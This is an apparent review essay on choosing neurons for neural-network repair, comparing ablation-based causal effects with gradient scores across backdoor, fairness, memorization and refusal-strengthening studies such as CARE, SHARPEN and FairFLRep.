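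Rushing and Nanda found that compensation is uneven. When they ablated single attention heads in several models on ordinary text, the amount restored varied widely between heads, and between words for the same head. Sometimes the model did better without the head. They estimate that the change in S restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this figure as a rough guide. A few neurons account for part of the remaining compensation. In one model with 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron in the last layer often made up for at least a tenth of a head's direct effect. The neurons that did this varied from prompt to prompt.

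They think the search for important components still works despite this, because a few components matter far more than the others. Even a large proportional error would usually leave those few at the top, and the mistakes should mostly affect borderline components. That is reassuring for finding the main neurons behind a defect, but less so for a tool like CARE that keeps a fixed 10%, since some components will always fall near the cutoff.

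### Does the network react, or does it always push back?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that in "self-repair", the part that seems to switch on when another fails was already active and partly cancelling the other's effect. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to a score, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. This looks like repair, but the later neuron is following the same rule as before.

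To tell the two accounts apart, they turned a neuron's signal down gradually. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. In each model they found one or two "core" neurons that accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the answer. They then forced these neurons to a series of values, which they describe by a dose:

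λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the forced value, m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the other statement.

A spare part that switches on should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, then jump. Ahmad and colleagues found something closer to a straight line:

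contribution of a later component = own + γλ

The constants "own" and γ differ from component to component. If "own" is 0.2 and γ is −0.5, the component contributes −0.3 at the normal dose of +1, 0.2 at 0 and 0.7 at −1. Lines fitted at these three doses predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. This proportion may not be typical, because they chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

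Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, where they found opposition between layers without ablating anything. They measured how closely the outputs of neighbouring layers point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). In five of seven model families, the average was around −0.2, so each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one added. Changing the strength of one layer's output made the next layer adjust its correction to match. GPT-2 and the Phi models don't show this pattern.

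If the counterweight account is right, the average causal effect of 0.3 correctly measures the neuron's effect in the intact network, where the counterweight opposes it. A gradient would match it, because a small reduction in the neuron's signal reduces the opposition in proportion. The 0.3 would mislead only someone who planned to change the counterweight too. If ablating the neuron instead switches on a spare part, the 0.3 describes the damaged network and understates what the neuron does in normal use. Ahmad and colleagues studied one main task, and they don't rule out components that are idle until an ablation activates them.

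Their dose formula also shows why zero ablation can compare neurons unfairly. Suppose one neuron's activation is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, and another's is 0.5 and −0.5. On a true statement, setting the second neuron to zero gives a dose of 0, which removes its signal. Setting the first to zero gives a dose of −2, which pushes it well past its value for a false statement. A ranking by zero ablation would therefore compare the effect of removing one neuron's signal with the effect of reversing and exaggerating the other's. Mean ablation has the same problem when the two activations in a pair are close together, and its dose reached a magnitude of 5.1 in these experiments. Patching each neuron with its value on the paired statement is fairer because the dose is always −1.

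### Effects too small to measure

In large models, the effect of a single neuron may be too small to measure. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) looked for the neurons behind mathematical reasoning in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 250,880 hidden neurons. Mishra measured a neuron's effect as the change in the model's loss on the words of its own reasoning about school maths problems when the neuron was removed, so a positive effect means removal makes the reasoning worse.

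The median effect of a single neuron was 0.000024. The model stores numbers in a format with two or three significant digits, and a disturbance the size of a rounding error changed the loss by about 0.0001. Mishra treats that change as the measurement floor, below which an effect can't be distinguished from rounding. Rankings from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.06 for single neurons, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100.

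Mishra then took 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared the effect of ablating each group with the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Ablating the group raised the loss in 90% of cases, but the sum was negative in all 50. The group effect was also typically only about a tenth the size of the sum. Mishra argues that individual effects cancel, which makes causal attribution to single neurons meaningless at this scale, whatever the method.

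Cancellation alone can't explain the difference in sign, because a sum of signed effects already accounts for it. If a group contained effects of +3 and −2 that didn't interact, both the sum and the group effect would be +1. The signs can differ only if neurons interact, as a₁ and a₂ do, or if the individual measurements contain errors. Random errors would have made some of the 50 sums positive, so a small constant error would fit better. If every individual measurement were 0.00002 too low, a hundred of them would add −0.002 to the sum, which could easily outweigh a group effect of 0.0002. Mishra also reports that attribution patching, the method used to estimate the neurons' effects, failed a validation check in which its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with real ablations.

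The floor doesn't apply to every defect, because it depends on the measure and the model. Loss averaged over long passages of reasoning draws on very many neurons, so each one's share is bound to be small. The true-or-false answers that Ahmad and colleagues studied depended heavily on one or two neurons, in models several times larger. A median is also a poor guide to the few neurons at the top of a ranking, which are the ones a repair would change. Mishra's results suggest that the top of the ranking contained useful information. Ablating the 1% of neurons with the highest scores raised the loss by 0.70, while ablating random groups raised it by at most 0.085. Mishra's study covers one family of models on one kind of problem, but repeating a ranking on two halves of the data is an easy check for any defect.

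Causal effects can also rank components badly when the measured outcome has little room to change. Mishra ranked attention heads by the effect of mean ablation, once on the loss for the final answer and once on the loss for the reasoning. The model had nearly always stated the answer in its reasoning and could copy it from there, so the loss on the final answer stayed close to zero whichever head was removed. In two 1.5-billion-parameter models, removing the lowest-ranked heads on the answer-based list left accuracy 28 and 32 points lower than removing the same number from the bottom of the reasoning-based list. The results for larger models were inconclusive.

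### Carrying a defect and being the place to correct it

A neuron that contributes to a defect may also contribute to correct predictions. Ghorbani and Zou looked for the filters that make Inception-v3 vulnerable to attacks in which tiny changes to an image make the network give it a label the attacker chose. Removing 16 filters cut the attacks' success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on normal images from 74% to 67%. Accuracy fell even though their measure subtracted accuracy on normal images from the attack's success rate to rank useful filters lower. A new attack designed for the modified network could still succeed.

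The best place for a correction may be a connection instead of a neuron. If a neuron that detects yellow squares supports both the attacker's label and a genuine road sign, setting it to zero damages both predictions. Reducing only its weight towards the attacker's label removes its contribution to the backdoor without affecting recognition of the road sign. The neuron's average causal effect on the defect is the same in either case, so it can't be used to choose between the two changes.

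A neuron can also help produce a defect by influencing another neuron that drives it, yet have no overall effect on the defect itself. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved his life, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller suggests that someone who wants to understand how a model works should trace at least some of these links between neurons, while someone who wants to edit it may need only the components that affect the output.

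Even that advice can rule out the best repair. Neuron c in the previous section's backdoored network responded only to the trigger but had no outgoing weight, so its causal and gradient scores were all zero. Yet giving c a weight of −1 towards the attacker's label would repair the network perfectly, lowering y from 1.15 to 0.15 on triggered images and changing nothing on clean ones. Of the scores in that section's table, only the correlation with the trigger would have identified c.

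## Testing a ranking by repairing the network

The made-up networks above show how each score can fail, but not how often this happens in networks trained for real tasks. Repair experiments offer some evidence. An engineer can repair the same network several times, changing only the score used to choose the neurons. If one score is better at finding the neurons behind a defect, repairs based on it should remove more of the defect and reduce accuracy less.

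Sun and colleagues ran such a comparison when they introduced CARE in 2022. It covered twelve repair tasks on nine networks: six fairness tasks, three backdoors and three broken safety rules. For each task, they selected the same number of neurons by average causal effect, by gradient and at random, and ran the same search for new weights each time. In a fourth version, the search could change every weight in the network.

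### The search for new weights

Each of the twenty candidates in CARE's particle swarm is a full set of new weights for the selected neurons. At every step, the program updates a candidate's velocity v and then its position x:

v ← 0.8v + r₁(p − x) + r₂(g − x)

x ← x + v

Here p is the best position the candidate has visited, g is the best position any candidate has visited, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 0.41. Suppose a single weight has x = 1, v = 0.1, p = 0.8 and g = 0.5. If both random numbers are 0.2, the new velocity is 0.08 − 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.06, so the weight moves to 0.94.

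The search takes at most 100 steps, and ends early if the network meets the requirement or ten steps in a row bring no improvement. Sun and colleagues write that every candidate starts at the original weights with a velocity of zero. That search would never move, because x, p and g would be equal and every term would be zero, so their program must add some variation at the start.

The best position is the one with the lowest weighted sum of violation and inaccuracy, the formula from the first section. For a backdoor, the violation is the share of triggered images that get the attacker's label. For a safety rule, it is the share of sampled inputs that break the rule. For fairness, it is the share of paired records in which changing the protected feature changes the network's answer. CARE therefore uses three measures of unfairness. It chooses the neurons by the difference in scores within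 a pair, guides the search by the share of changed answers, and judges the result by the gap between groups. A neuron that strongly affects one of these measures could affect the others less.

### Twelve repairs

Each cell in the table gives the percentage of the defect that the repair removed, followed in brackets by the resulting drop in accuracy in percentage points. The averages come from the individual results.

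| Task | ACE | Gradient | Random | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, race | 72.2 (3.2) | 99.5 (12.2) | 99.5 (14.2) | 100 (13.2) |
| Census, age | 30.5 (2.2) | 94.9 (18.2) | 99.9 (10.2) | 98.5 (14.2) |
| Census, gender | 46.2 (2.2) | 66.9 (14.2) | 73.8 (11.2) | 92.3 (10.2) |
| Credit, age | 99.2 (0) | 13.7 (40.0) | 43.2 (12.0) | 2.7 (35.0) |
| Credit, gender | 28.5 (0) | 73.5 (20.0) | 59.9 (19.0) | 13.5 (42.0) |
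| Bank marketing, age | 94.9 (1.3) | 93.0 (2.3) | 65.6 (4.3) | 100 (6.3) |
| **Fairness average** | 61.9 (1.5) | 73.6 (17.8) | 73.7 (11.8) | 67.8 (20.1) |
| Backdoor, traffic signs | 100 (0.0) | 1.7 (0.3) | 0.5 (0.5) | 39.0 (0.6) |
| Backdoor, digits | 98.7 (0.4) | 10.6 (0.2) | 9.4 (0) | 52.2 (0.4) |
| Backdoor, clothing | 99.7 (−0.6) | 70.0 (0.2) | 9.4 (6.3) | 17.3 (0.3) |
| **Backdoor average** | 99.5 (−0.1) | 27.4 (0.2) | 6.4 (2.3) | 36.2 (0.4) |
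| Safety, ACAS Xu network 1 | 99.4 (0) | 0.0 (0) | 2.1 (0) | 57.1 (0.0) |
| Safety, ACAS Xu network 2 | 100 (0) | 92.5 (0) | 64.4 (0) | 74.9 (0) |
| Safety, ACAS Xu network 3 | 100 (0) | 99.3 (0) | 43.1 (0) | 34.8 (0.1) |
| **Safety average** | 99.8 (0) | 64.0 (0) | 36.5 (0) | 55.6 (0.0) |

Repairs based on the average causal effect worked best on all three backdoors. After the gradient-based repair, the traffic-sign network still gave the attacker's label to 96% of triggered images. On the safety rules, gradient-based repairs worked almost as well as those based on the average causal effect in two networks but did not help in the third.

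The fairness results are harder to interpret. Choosing neurons by gradients or at random removed more of the gap on average, but lowered accuracy by 17.8 and 11.8 points respectively, compared with 1.5 for the average causal effect. A fairness gap is easy to close if accuracy doesn't matter, since a network that gives everyone the same answer has no gap. The percentages also depend on how far each network started above its limit. The census network began only slightly above its limit for the gender gap, so removing 23% of that gap was enough. The accuracy lost is more informative, and repairs guided by the average causal effect lost the least on all six tasks.

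The results for the third ACAS Xu network call for some caution. In this comparison, CARE repairs the network completely, but another table in the same paper shows 0.14% of the violations remaining. The paper also reports that CARE leads a rival safety-repair tool by 2.2 points, although the averages it lists differ by 5.6. Sun and colleagues revised the paper in July 2022 and may not have updated every figure. Without the third network, the safety average drops to 46.3% for gradients and 33.2% for random choice, but the order of the methods stays the same.

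These results show at least that CARE's ranking contains information that a random choice doesn't. That wasn't obvious from its formula, which can place a neuron that carries a bias below one that hardly matters. In the census network, the repair lowered accuracy only slightly but also closed less of the gap, as would happen if the ranking favoured neurons with little influence on the network's answers. That explanation doesn't fit the credit network, where the repair removed 99% of the age gap without lowering accuracy, while random choice removed 43% and lowered accuracy by 12 points. Each result is an average of five runs, and Sun and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied.

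### Why gradients may have done worse

Sun and colleagues treat the comparison as evidence for causal localization over gradients. For fairness, though, their gradient score is the derivative of the network's output for the favourable answer, not of the gap between paired records. As the work experience example showed, that derivative can be largest for neurons that contribute nothing to the gap. In a census network, those are the neurons that matter most for predicting income, so letting a search change them should reduce accuracy. The gradient-based repairs did lose more accuracy on average than the random ones. The fairness results are therefore good evidence against differentiating the favourable output, but weak evidence against gradients in general.

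A closer comparison would use the gradient of the gap itself, or attribution patching between the paired records. Sun and colleagues didn't test either of these, activation times gradient, or integrated gradients.

The backdoor tasks may be a better test. If the "favourable" output in those tasks was the score of the attacker's label, both methods used the same quantity, and the difference between 99.5% and 27.4% could reflect saturation. That explanation depends partly on whether the derivatives came from clean or triggered images, which Sun and colleagues don't specify.

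The search settings also favoured CARE. Sun and colleagues chose α, the weight on accuracy, separately for each task by looking at how CARE's repairs turned out, and then reused those values for the other selections. They set α to 0.1 for the credit network because its accuracy stayed stable at every setting. The search then minimized

0.9 × violation + 0.1 × (1 − accuracy)

With this formula, a change that lowers the violation by 10 points is worthwhile even if accuracy falls by 40, since it gains 0.09 and loses 0.04. Accuracy did fall by 40 points when the search repaired the credit network's age gap using the neurons with the highest gradients. CARE would normally reject this repair, because it returns an error if accuracy drops by more than 3 points, and the user is then supposed to try a larger α. The experiment doesn't show how well a repair using these neurons would have worked with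 a larger α.

Other limitations apply to every selection method. In the backdoor tasks, Sun and colleagues assumed the defender didn't know the trigger, so they reconstructed one from the network. They added it to the test images and used those images both to guide the search and to measure its success. A drop of 99.5% therefore doesn't measure how often the attacker's own trigger would still work, or how the repair would perform on images the search hadn't used. They also restricted backdoor repairs to the dense layers, so no selection method could have chosen a neuron in a convolutional layer, which is where BadNets traced its backdoor.

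### Comparing a faulty network with a clean one

SHARPEN replaces both parts of CARE. Sun, Chen and colleagues score neurons with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of the Shapley value, instead of forcing the neurons to take fixed values. Deep SHAP works backwards through the network like a gradient calculation, but at each nonlinear step it replaces the derivative with the average slope between a reference input and the actual one.

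This avoids some cases of saturation. In the backdoored network with y = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2a) + 0.3b, the trigger changes the sum inside the ReLU from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output from 1 to 0. The ReLU's derivative on a triggered image is zero, but the slope between the two states is (0 − 1) / (−1 − 1) = 0.5. Multiplying this slope by the weights on either side, −2 and −1, gives 1, so neuron a gets credit for the whole backdoor. Sun, Chen and colleagues present SHARPEN as gradient-free. Its weight search uses no gradients, but its localization is more like a corrected gradient than an intervention.

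For a backdoor, SHARPEN computes each neuron's contribution in the faulty network and in a clean version of the same network, using the same triggered image. The score is the absolute difference:

score(j) = |contribution in the faulty network − contribution in the clean network|

A neuron that contributes 0.15 to both versions, as b might, scores zero, so the ranking leaves out legitimate evidence for the attacker's label. SHARPEN first averages the scores within each layer to find the layers that changed most, then picks individual neurons or filters inside them.

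The need for a clean network is an obvious difficulty. In these experiments, the clean network is the one from before the attack. Sun, Chen and colleagues had it because they planted the backdoors themselves, by training an ordinary network for ten more rounds with backdoored images. An engineer who had that earlier version could go back to using it. The comparison makes more sense when the newer network has learned something worth keeping, as NeuRecover assumes. It is less clear what should serve as the clean network in fairness repair, where the network may have been biased from the beginning.

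SHARPEN finds new weights using an evolution strategy called CMA-ES. It draws candidate changes from a bell-shaped distribution and, after each round, shifts and stretches the distribution towards the candidates that did best. This is how it learns which weights need to change together. The next table compares SHARPEN with CARE, with results averaged over three kinds of backdoor: a visible patch, a faint watermark and a slight warping of the image. The first two columns of results give percentage changes from the unrepaired network.

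| Network | Attack success removed, CARE / SHARPEN | Change in accuracy, CARE / SHARPEN | Seconds, CARE / SHARPEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, small photographs | 97.9 / 98.7 | −5.8 / −1.0 | 509 / 32 |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | 94.4 / 99.97 | −4.3 / +4.7 | 589 / 28 |
| VGG16, larger photographs | 0.8 / 91.9 | −2.2 / −5.3 | 39,867 / 181 |

CARE worked reasonably well on the first two networks but barely affected the backdoors in VGG16, despite more than eleven hours of computing. Scoring the neurons took about nine and a half of those hours, compared with 12 seconds for SHARPEN. SHARPEN removed the patch backdoor from VGG16 but reduced the network's accuracy by 11.3%.

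The table doesn't show whether CARE selected the wrong neurons in VGG16 or its particle swarm failed to find good weights for the right ones. SHARPEN differs from CARE in both how it scores neurons and how it searches for new weights, so its advantage could come from either.

A separate experiment isolates SHARPEN's ranking by giving CMA-ES the highest-ranked neurons, the same number of random neurons, or the lowest-ranked ones.

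| Task | Highest-ranked | Random | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor in VGG13 | 99.1% removed | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Attacks by tiny image changes on VGG13 | 95.0% removed | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Racial gap in the census network | 90.8% removed | 36.4% | 16.7% |

On the first two tasks, repairing neurons chosen by SHARPEN's ranking removed the defect almost completely, while repairing random neurons had no effect. Part of this difference may come from choosing the right layers, if the random neurons came from the whole network. The fairness task is more informative because repairing lower-ranked neurons gave worse results, and because repairing random neurons closed over a third of the gap, which suggests that the bias was less concentrated than the backdoor.

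Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that the lowest-ranked neurons are more important for the network's normal task than for the defect, but the accuracy figures don't support this very well. Changing those neurons lowered accuracy by 0.14% and 0.06% on the two VGG13 tasks, less than changing random neurons did, so they probably matter little to either the normal task or the defect. The explanation fits only the census network, where accuracy fell by 3.05%.

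They also repaired the same highest-ranked neurons with a different search algorithm. It removed 87% of the unfairness on average, compared with 78% for CMA-ES, but reduced accuracy by 3.0% instead of 1.8%. The ranking is therefore useful with more than one search algorithm. The experiment didn't test neurons chosen by average causal effect or by a plain gradient, so it doesn't extend CARE's original comparison to larger networks.

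IDNN, one of the rival tools in the fairness tests, repairs a network by freezing the outputs of the chosen neurons. It removed 68% of the unfairness and reduced accuracy by 4.0%. Freezing a neuron's output is the intervention do(x = β), so an average causal effect measured at that value and compared with the untouched network predicts the effect of repairing one neuron. If the repair instead changes a neuron's weights, the neuron can still respond differently to different inputs, and the score is much less informative about the outcome.

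### Gradients aimed at unfairness

Another tool shows what a gradient can do with a more suitable target. *FairFLRep* adapts Arachne's two measures, gradient loss and forward impact, to differences between groups. It considers only the weights that lead into the last layer. When the task is to predict the protected attribute itself, such as gender from a photograph, its score for a weight w is

score(w) = W₁ × g(wrong, deprived) / [1 + g(wrong, favoured)] − W₂ × g(right, deprived) / [1 + g(right, favoured)]

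Here g is either the gradient loss or the forward impact of w, measured on the inputs in brackets. The "deprived" group is the one the network treats worse, and the "favoured" group is the one it treats better. W₁ is the deprived group's error rate divided by the favoured group's, and W₂ is the favoured group's accuracy divided by the deprived group's.

Suppose the network misclassifies three of five women and one of five men. Then W₁ is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and W₂ is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. If a weight has a gradient loss of 4 on the misclassified women, 1 on the misclassified men, 2 on the correctly classified women and 1 on the correctly classified men, its score is

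3 × 4/2 − 2 × 2/2 = 4

So weights score higher if they are involved in the deprived group's errors but not in its correct answers. The tool calculates one score from the gradient losses and another from the forward impacts, then keeps the weights on the Pareto front, as Arachne does. One weakness is that the score depends on the scale of the gradients. If they are all around 0.01, every denominator is close to 1 and the favoured group hardly affects the score.

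"FairFLRep" tests the method on four face image datasets and four tabular datasets. It reports consistently better fairness than existing methods, including Arachne, while preserving accuracy. The preserved accuracy is slightly surprising because the particle swarm search minimizes only unfairness. An ablation found that considering fairness matters both when choosing the weights and when changing them. This fits the earlier explanation of CARE's results, that the gradient did badly because it was computed for the wrong quantity.

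"FairFLRep" also criticizes a rival tool, MOON, for relying on statistical correlations, which is the usual criticism of gradients. MOON finds suspicious neurons by how often they are active, and "FairFLRep" argues that this limits its ability to capture causes. It presents its own gradient-based method as more precise. The criticism is fair against activation counts, for the reasons discussed with DeepFault, but it is odd that one group of repair researchers faults gradients for being correlational while another offers them as an improvement on a correlational method.

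Liu and colleagues (2024) continued the causal approach with counterfactual causality-based repair. According to Vares and Johnson, this method uses counterfactuals to trace faulty neurons and adjusts them with NSGA-III, an evolutionary algorithm that handles several goals at once. Such an algorithm produces a range of trade-offs between fixing the defect and keeping accuracy, so the engineer doesn't have to choose α in advance. Vares and Johnson say that the method improved fairness and security, but that it is computationally complex, reduced accuracy in some cases, and remains uncertain for larger networks.

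They also complain that researchers have no agreed benchmark for causal repair. The tools above use different networks, thresholds, searches and definitions of unfairness. For example, CARE measures the gap between groups in percentage points, while SHARPEN uses a divergence between two probability distributions. These differences make it hard to compare a removal of 60% across papers.

### Planting a memory in known neurons

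A more direct way to test a ranking is to decide beforehand where the right neurons are. Chang, Thomason and Jia did this for memorized text in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2024). Language models can memorize some passages of their training data, and someone who wants to remove such a passage has to find the neurons responsible, just as an engineer repairing a defect does.

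*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes two tests of localization methods. In the injection test, researchers make a model memorize a passage by training only a small set of its weights, then check whether a method can find the neurons those weights belong to. In the deletion test, they start with a passage the model memorized by itself, remove the neurons a method ranks highest, and check whether the model can still produce the passage. The deletion test resembles the repair experiments, but in the injection test the correct neurons are known and nothing is repaired.

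*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) summarizes the results. Methods from network pruning, where researchers learn which parts of a network they can remove, looked promising, especially Hard Concrete. But removing the chosen neurons often damaged the model's memory of other passages too. So a method can find neurons that contribute to a memory and still lack specificity, because those neurons help store many memories.

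The known answer is valuable because other tests of localization can be circular. *LACUNA* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark of this kind, points out that comparing a method with neurons chosen by some attribution score measures only how well the two methods agree, and both could be wrong. It calls the 2024 test a valuable first step but criticizes it for changing the selected weights without balancing this against ordinary language modelling, so the planted memory may not resemble a natural one. *LACUNA* plants information in individual weights instead of whole neurons, and it chooses those weights before the model sees the text.

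Even a benchmark with a planted answer can mark a method wrong for choosing a neuron that matters, which is a problem when comparing causal effects with gradients. Suppose the training changes only neuron x, which passes its signal to neuron u, and u passes it to the output. Ablating either neuron erases the memory, so their average causal effects are equal, but the benchmark counts x as correct and u as a mistake. It tests whether a method can find where training changed the network, and a method could do badly at that while measuring each neuron's effect accurately.

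### A cause isn't always the best place to edit

Hase and colleagues raised a more fundamental doubt in 2023, when they studied methods for editing facts in language models. Some of these methods use causal tracing to choose where to edit. Researchers disturb the processing of a question until the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore the original activations in one part of the model. If the right answer comes back, that part carries the fact. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, so it measures a real causal effect, but they found that this effect didn't predict where an edit would work best.

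The result makes sense because an edit can change an answer without undoing the computation that produced it. The edit can add a new signal at another point, strong enough to override the old one, as the repair through neuron c did in the backdoored network. Replacing the causal score with a gradient wouldn't obviously help, since attribution patching estimates the same effect that activation patching measures.

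Later evidence is mixed on whether localization helps unlearning and editing. *LACUNA* cites a 2025 finding that when unlearning or editing succeeds, it is not because it targets the parameters that localization methods select. By contrast, *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that its method for editing individual neurons worked less well when the neurons were chosen at random. It also found that choosing more neurons helped the model absorb the new fact but increased the risk of altering unrelated memories.

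These findings are compatible. A random neuron in a large model probably has little to do with the fact in question, so beating a random choice shows only that the ranking carries some information. Hase and colleagues set a harder test, that a larger causal effect should mean a better place to edit. CARE's twelve repairs pass the easier test but provide little evidence on the harder one, because they include no comparison between high-scoring and middling neurons. SHARPEN's fairness task provides more, since its results got steadily worse from the top of the ranking to the bottom, but that is one task on one small network.

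A ranking can also go out of date during the repair. CARE scores the neurons once and then changes a tenth of them together. If a network has two interchangeable trigger detectors, for instance, the second becomes decisive only after the search has disabled the first. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) makes a related criticism of localization in language models during training. It compares gradient-based, intervention-based and circuit-based ways of choosing what to update, and reports that its own method, which looks ahead to the model's future state, is more stable than the static methods.

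An engineer could instead repeat the scoring as the weights change. Each repeat with CARE's method would add about two minutes for the census network and over nine hours for VGG16. A gradient score needs only another backward pass per input, so it may be more practical during a long repair, even if an average causal effect gives a better ranking at the start.

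## Ranking neurons in large language models

Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, has 32 layers of 14,336 hidden neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Measuring the effect of ablating each neuron on 100 prompts takes about 46 million forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of the model on one prompt. Computing a gradient score for every neuron takes 100 forward passes and 100 backward passes. At 100 passes a second, the ablations would take more than five days and the gradients about two seconds. Trying five forced values for each neuron would take almost four weeks.

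An engineer can combine the two methods, much as Kramár and colleagues did, by using a gradient score to pick the 1,000 most promising neurons and ablating only those. The ablations take about 100,000 more forward passes, or 17 minutes at the same speed. How well this works depends on how well the gradient score predicts the effect of ablation.

### How well gradients predict ablation

Much of the early evidence comes from pruning, where researchers remove the least important parts of a network to make it smaller and faster. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov and co-authors (2019) used gradients to estimate how much removing a filter would change an image-recognition network's loss. They reported that these estimates had a correlation above 93% with a more reliable estimate of the filter's importance. However, pruning is a less demanding test of a ranking than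 repair, because the ranking only has to identify filters that hardly matter. Mistakes in the order of the most important filters do no harm.

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, scored the neurons of seven language models by activation times gradient on seven tasks, including law exams, school maths and translation, then set the highest-scoring 0.5% to zero. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B on the maths problems fell from 80% to 0.8%, but only to 75% when the same number of random neurons were zeroed. Performance collapsed similarly for most other combinations of model and task, although it took more than about 100 neurons to cause a clear decline.

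Qwen3-8B's score of zero on PIQA is suspicious, however. PIQA consists of two-choice questions about everyday physical situations, so a model that had lost only its knowledge of physics would still get about half of them right by guessing. Qwen3-8B had probably stopped giving usable answers, which means that the method found neurons the model needs, but not necessarily neurons for physics. The random controls were also erratic. On one of the law exams, zeroing random neurons lowered one model's accuracy from 35% to 10% and raised another's from 14% to 44%.

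In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared seven rankings of weight rows in five models. A row is all the weights that produce one number in a layer. Setting a row and its bias to zero fixes that number at zero, which is the intervention do(x = 0). The rows include more than hidden neurons, because attention layers have rows too.

For each ranking, they removed the 30% of rows with the lowest scores and measured the model's perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next word. A perplexity of 10 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. They then repeated the test on the intact model, this time removing the 30% with the highest scores. With a good ranking, the first removal does little damage and the second does a lot. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

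| Ranking | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Weights times typical input (Wanda) | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.8 | 1,400,000 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Last two combined | 66.1 | 1,540,000 |

The three rankings at the bottom were far better at finding rows the model didn't need. The second column is less informative, because a model with a perplexity of one million is as useless as one with eight million. Eswar and colleagues summarize each ranking by subtracting the first column from the second, but this gives average activation more than half the score of integrated gradients, even though the rows it ranked lowest were essential.

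Their audit also shows the limits of repeating a ranking on different data to see whether it changes, a check that an earlier section recommended. A large change shows that a ranking is unreliable, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. When they scored the rows with 8 text samples instead of 128, the ranking by average activation barely changed (a correlation of 0.994), while the ranking by relevance propagation changed the most (0.913).

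### Eight scores compared

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) compared eight scores for single neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They wanted to find small groups of neurons that do the same job on many prompts, such as choosing a word that starts with a vowel after "an", rather than to find a defect.

They used each score to pick the top five neurons in every layer for each of about a million prompts, then grouped neurons that appeared together unusually often. To test a group, they checked that removing it changed the model's prediction substantially, and that keeping it while removing the other neurons in the same layers, except a few that are active on most prompts, left the prediction nearly intact. They also checked that those layers mattered to the prediction. The table shows the share of 852,263 prompts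 for which at least one group passed.

| Score | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardized activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the word that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of the neuron's outgoing weights | 2.74% |
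| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardized activation alone | 2.53% |
| Randomly shuffled groups | 2.91% |

The gradient alone did much better than activation alone, and multiplying the two worked best. This is expected from the earlier examples of neurons that had a steep derivative but whose activations hardly changed. The choice of quantity to differentiate mattered less.

The activation scores did slightly worse than the shuffled groups, but the comparison put the activation scores at a disadvantage. Shilov and colleagues made the shuffled groups by exchanging neurons between groups that activation times gradient had found, so even the random baseline consisted of neurons selected using the gradient. Their measure also rewards finding whole groups that recur across prompts, not predicting the effect of ablating one neuron.

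There is still little direct evidence on how well gradient scores match ablation for single neurons. Dhamdhere and colleagues and Mishra found considerably different correlations between the two, in one image network and one small language model. The newer studies show that gradient scores find important groups of neurons much more often than activation does, but an engineer can't rely on the exact order in which the scores rank neurons.

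### Two lists that both work

Removing a third of a model's rows is very different from repairing a defect. Eswar and colleagues ran a second test that comes closer, on models that answered harmful requests they should have refused. For each prompt they calculated

m = average score of words that open a refusal − average score of words that open a compliant answer

Then they looked for rows that lowered m. A row ranked high if it pushed the model more strongly towards complying with harmful prompts than with matched harmless ones, and its score fell if it was important for ordinary text. Zeroing the highest-ranked rows should make the model refuse more harmful requests.

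The next table compares the rows that relevance propagation chose in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with rows chosen at random. Each random selection took the same number of rows from each layer as relevance propagation did, so the comparison shows whether the ranking found the right rows or only the right layers. The figures for random rows are averages over three selections.

| Kind of request | Rows zeroed | Refused, chosen rows | Refused, random rows |
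|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

The unedited model refused 49% of the hate requests, so zeroing random rows made it less likely to refuse them. Zeroing rows chosen by average activation lowered refusals further, to 12%, so choosing the right layers clearly wasn't enough.

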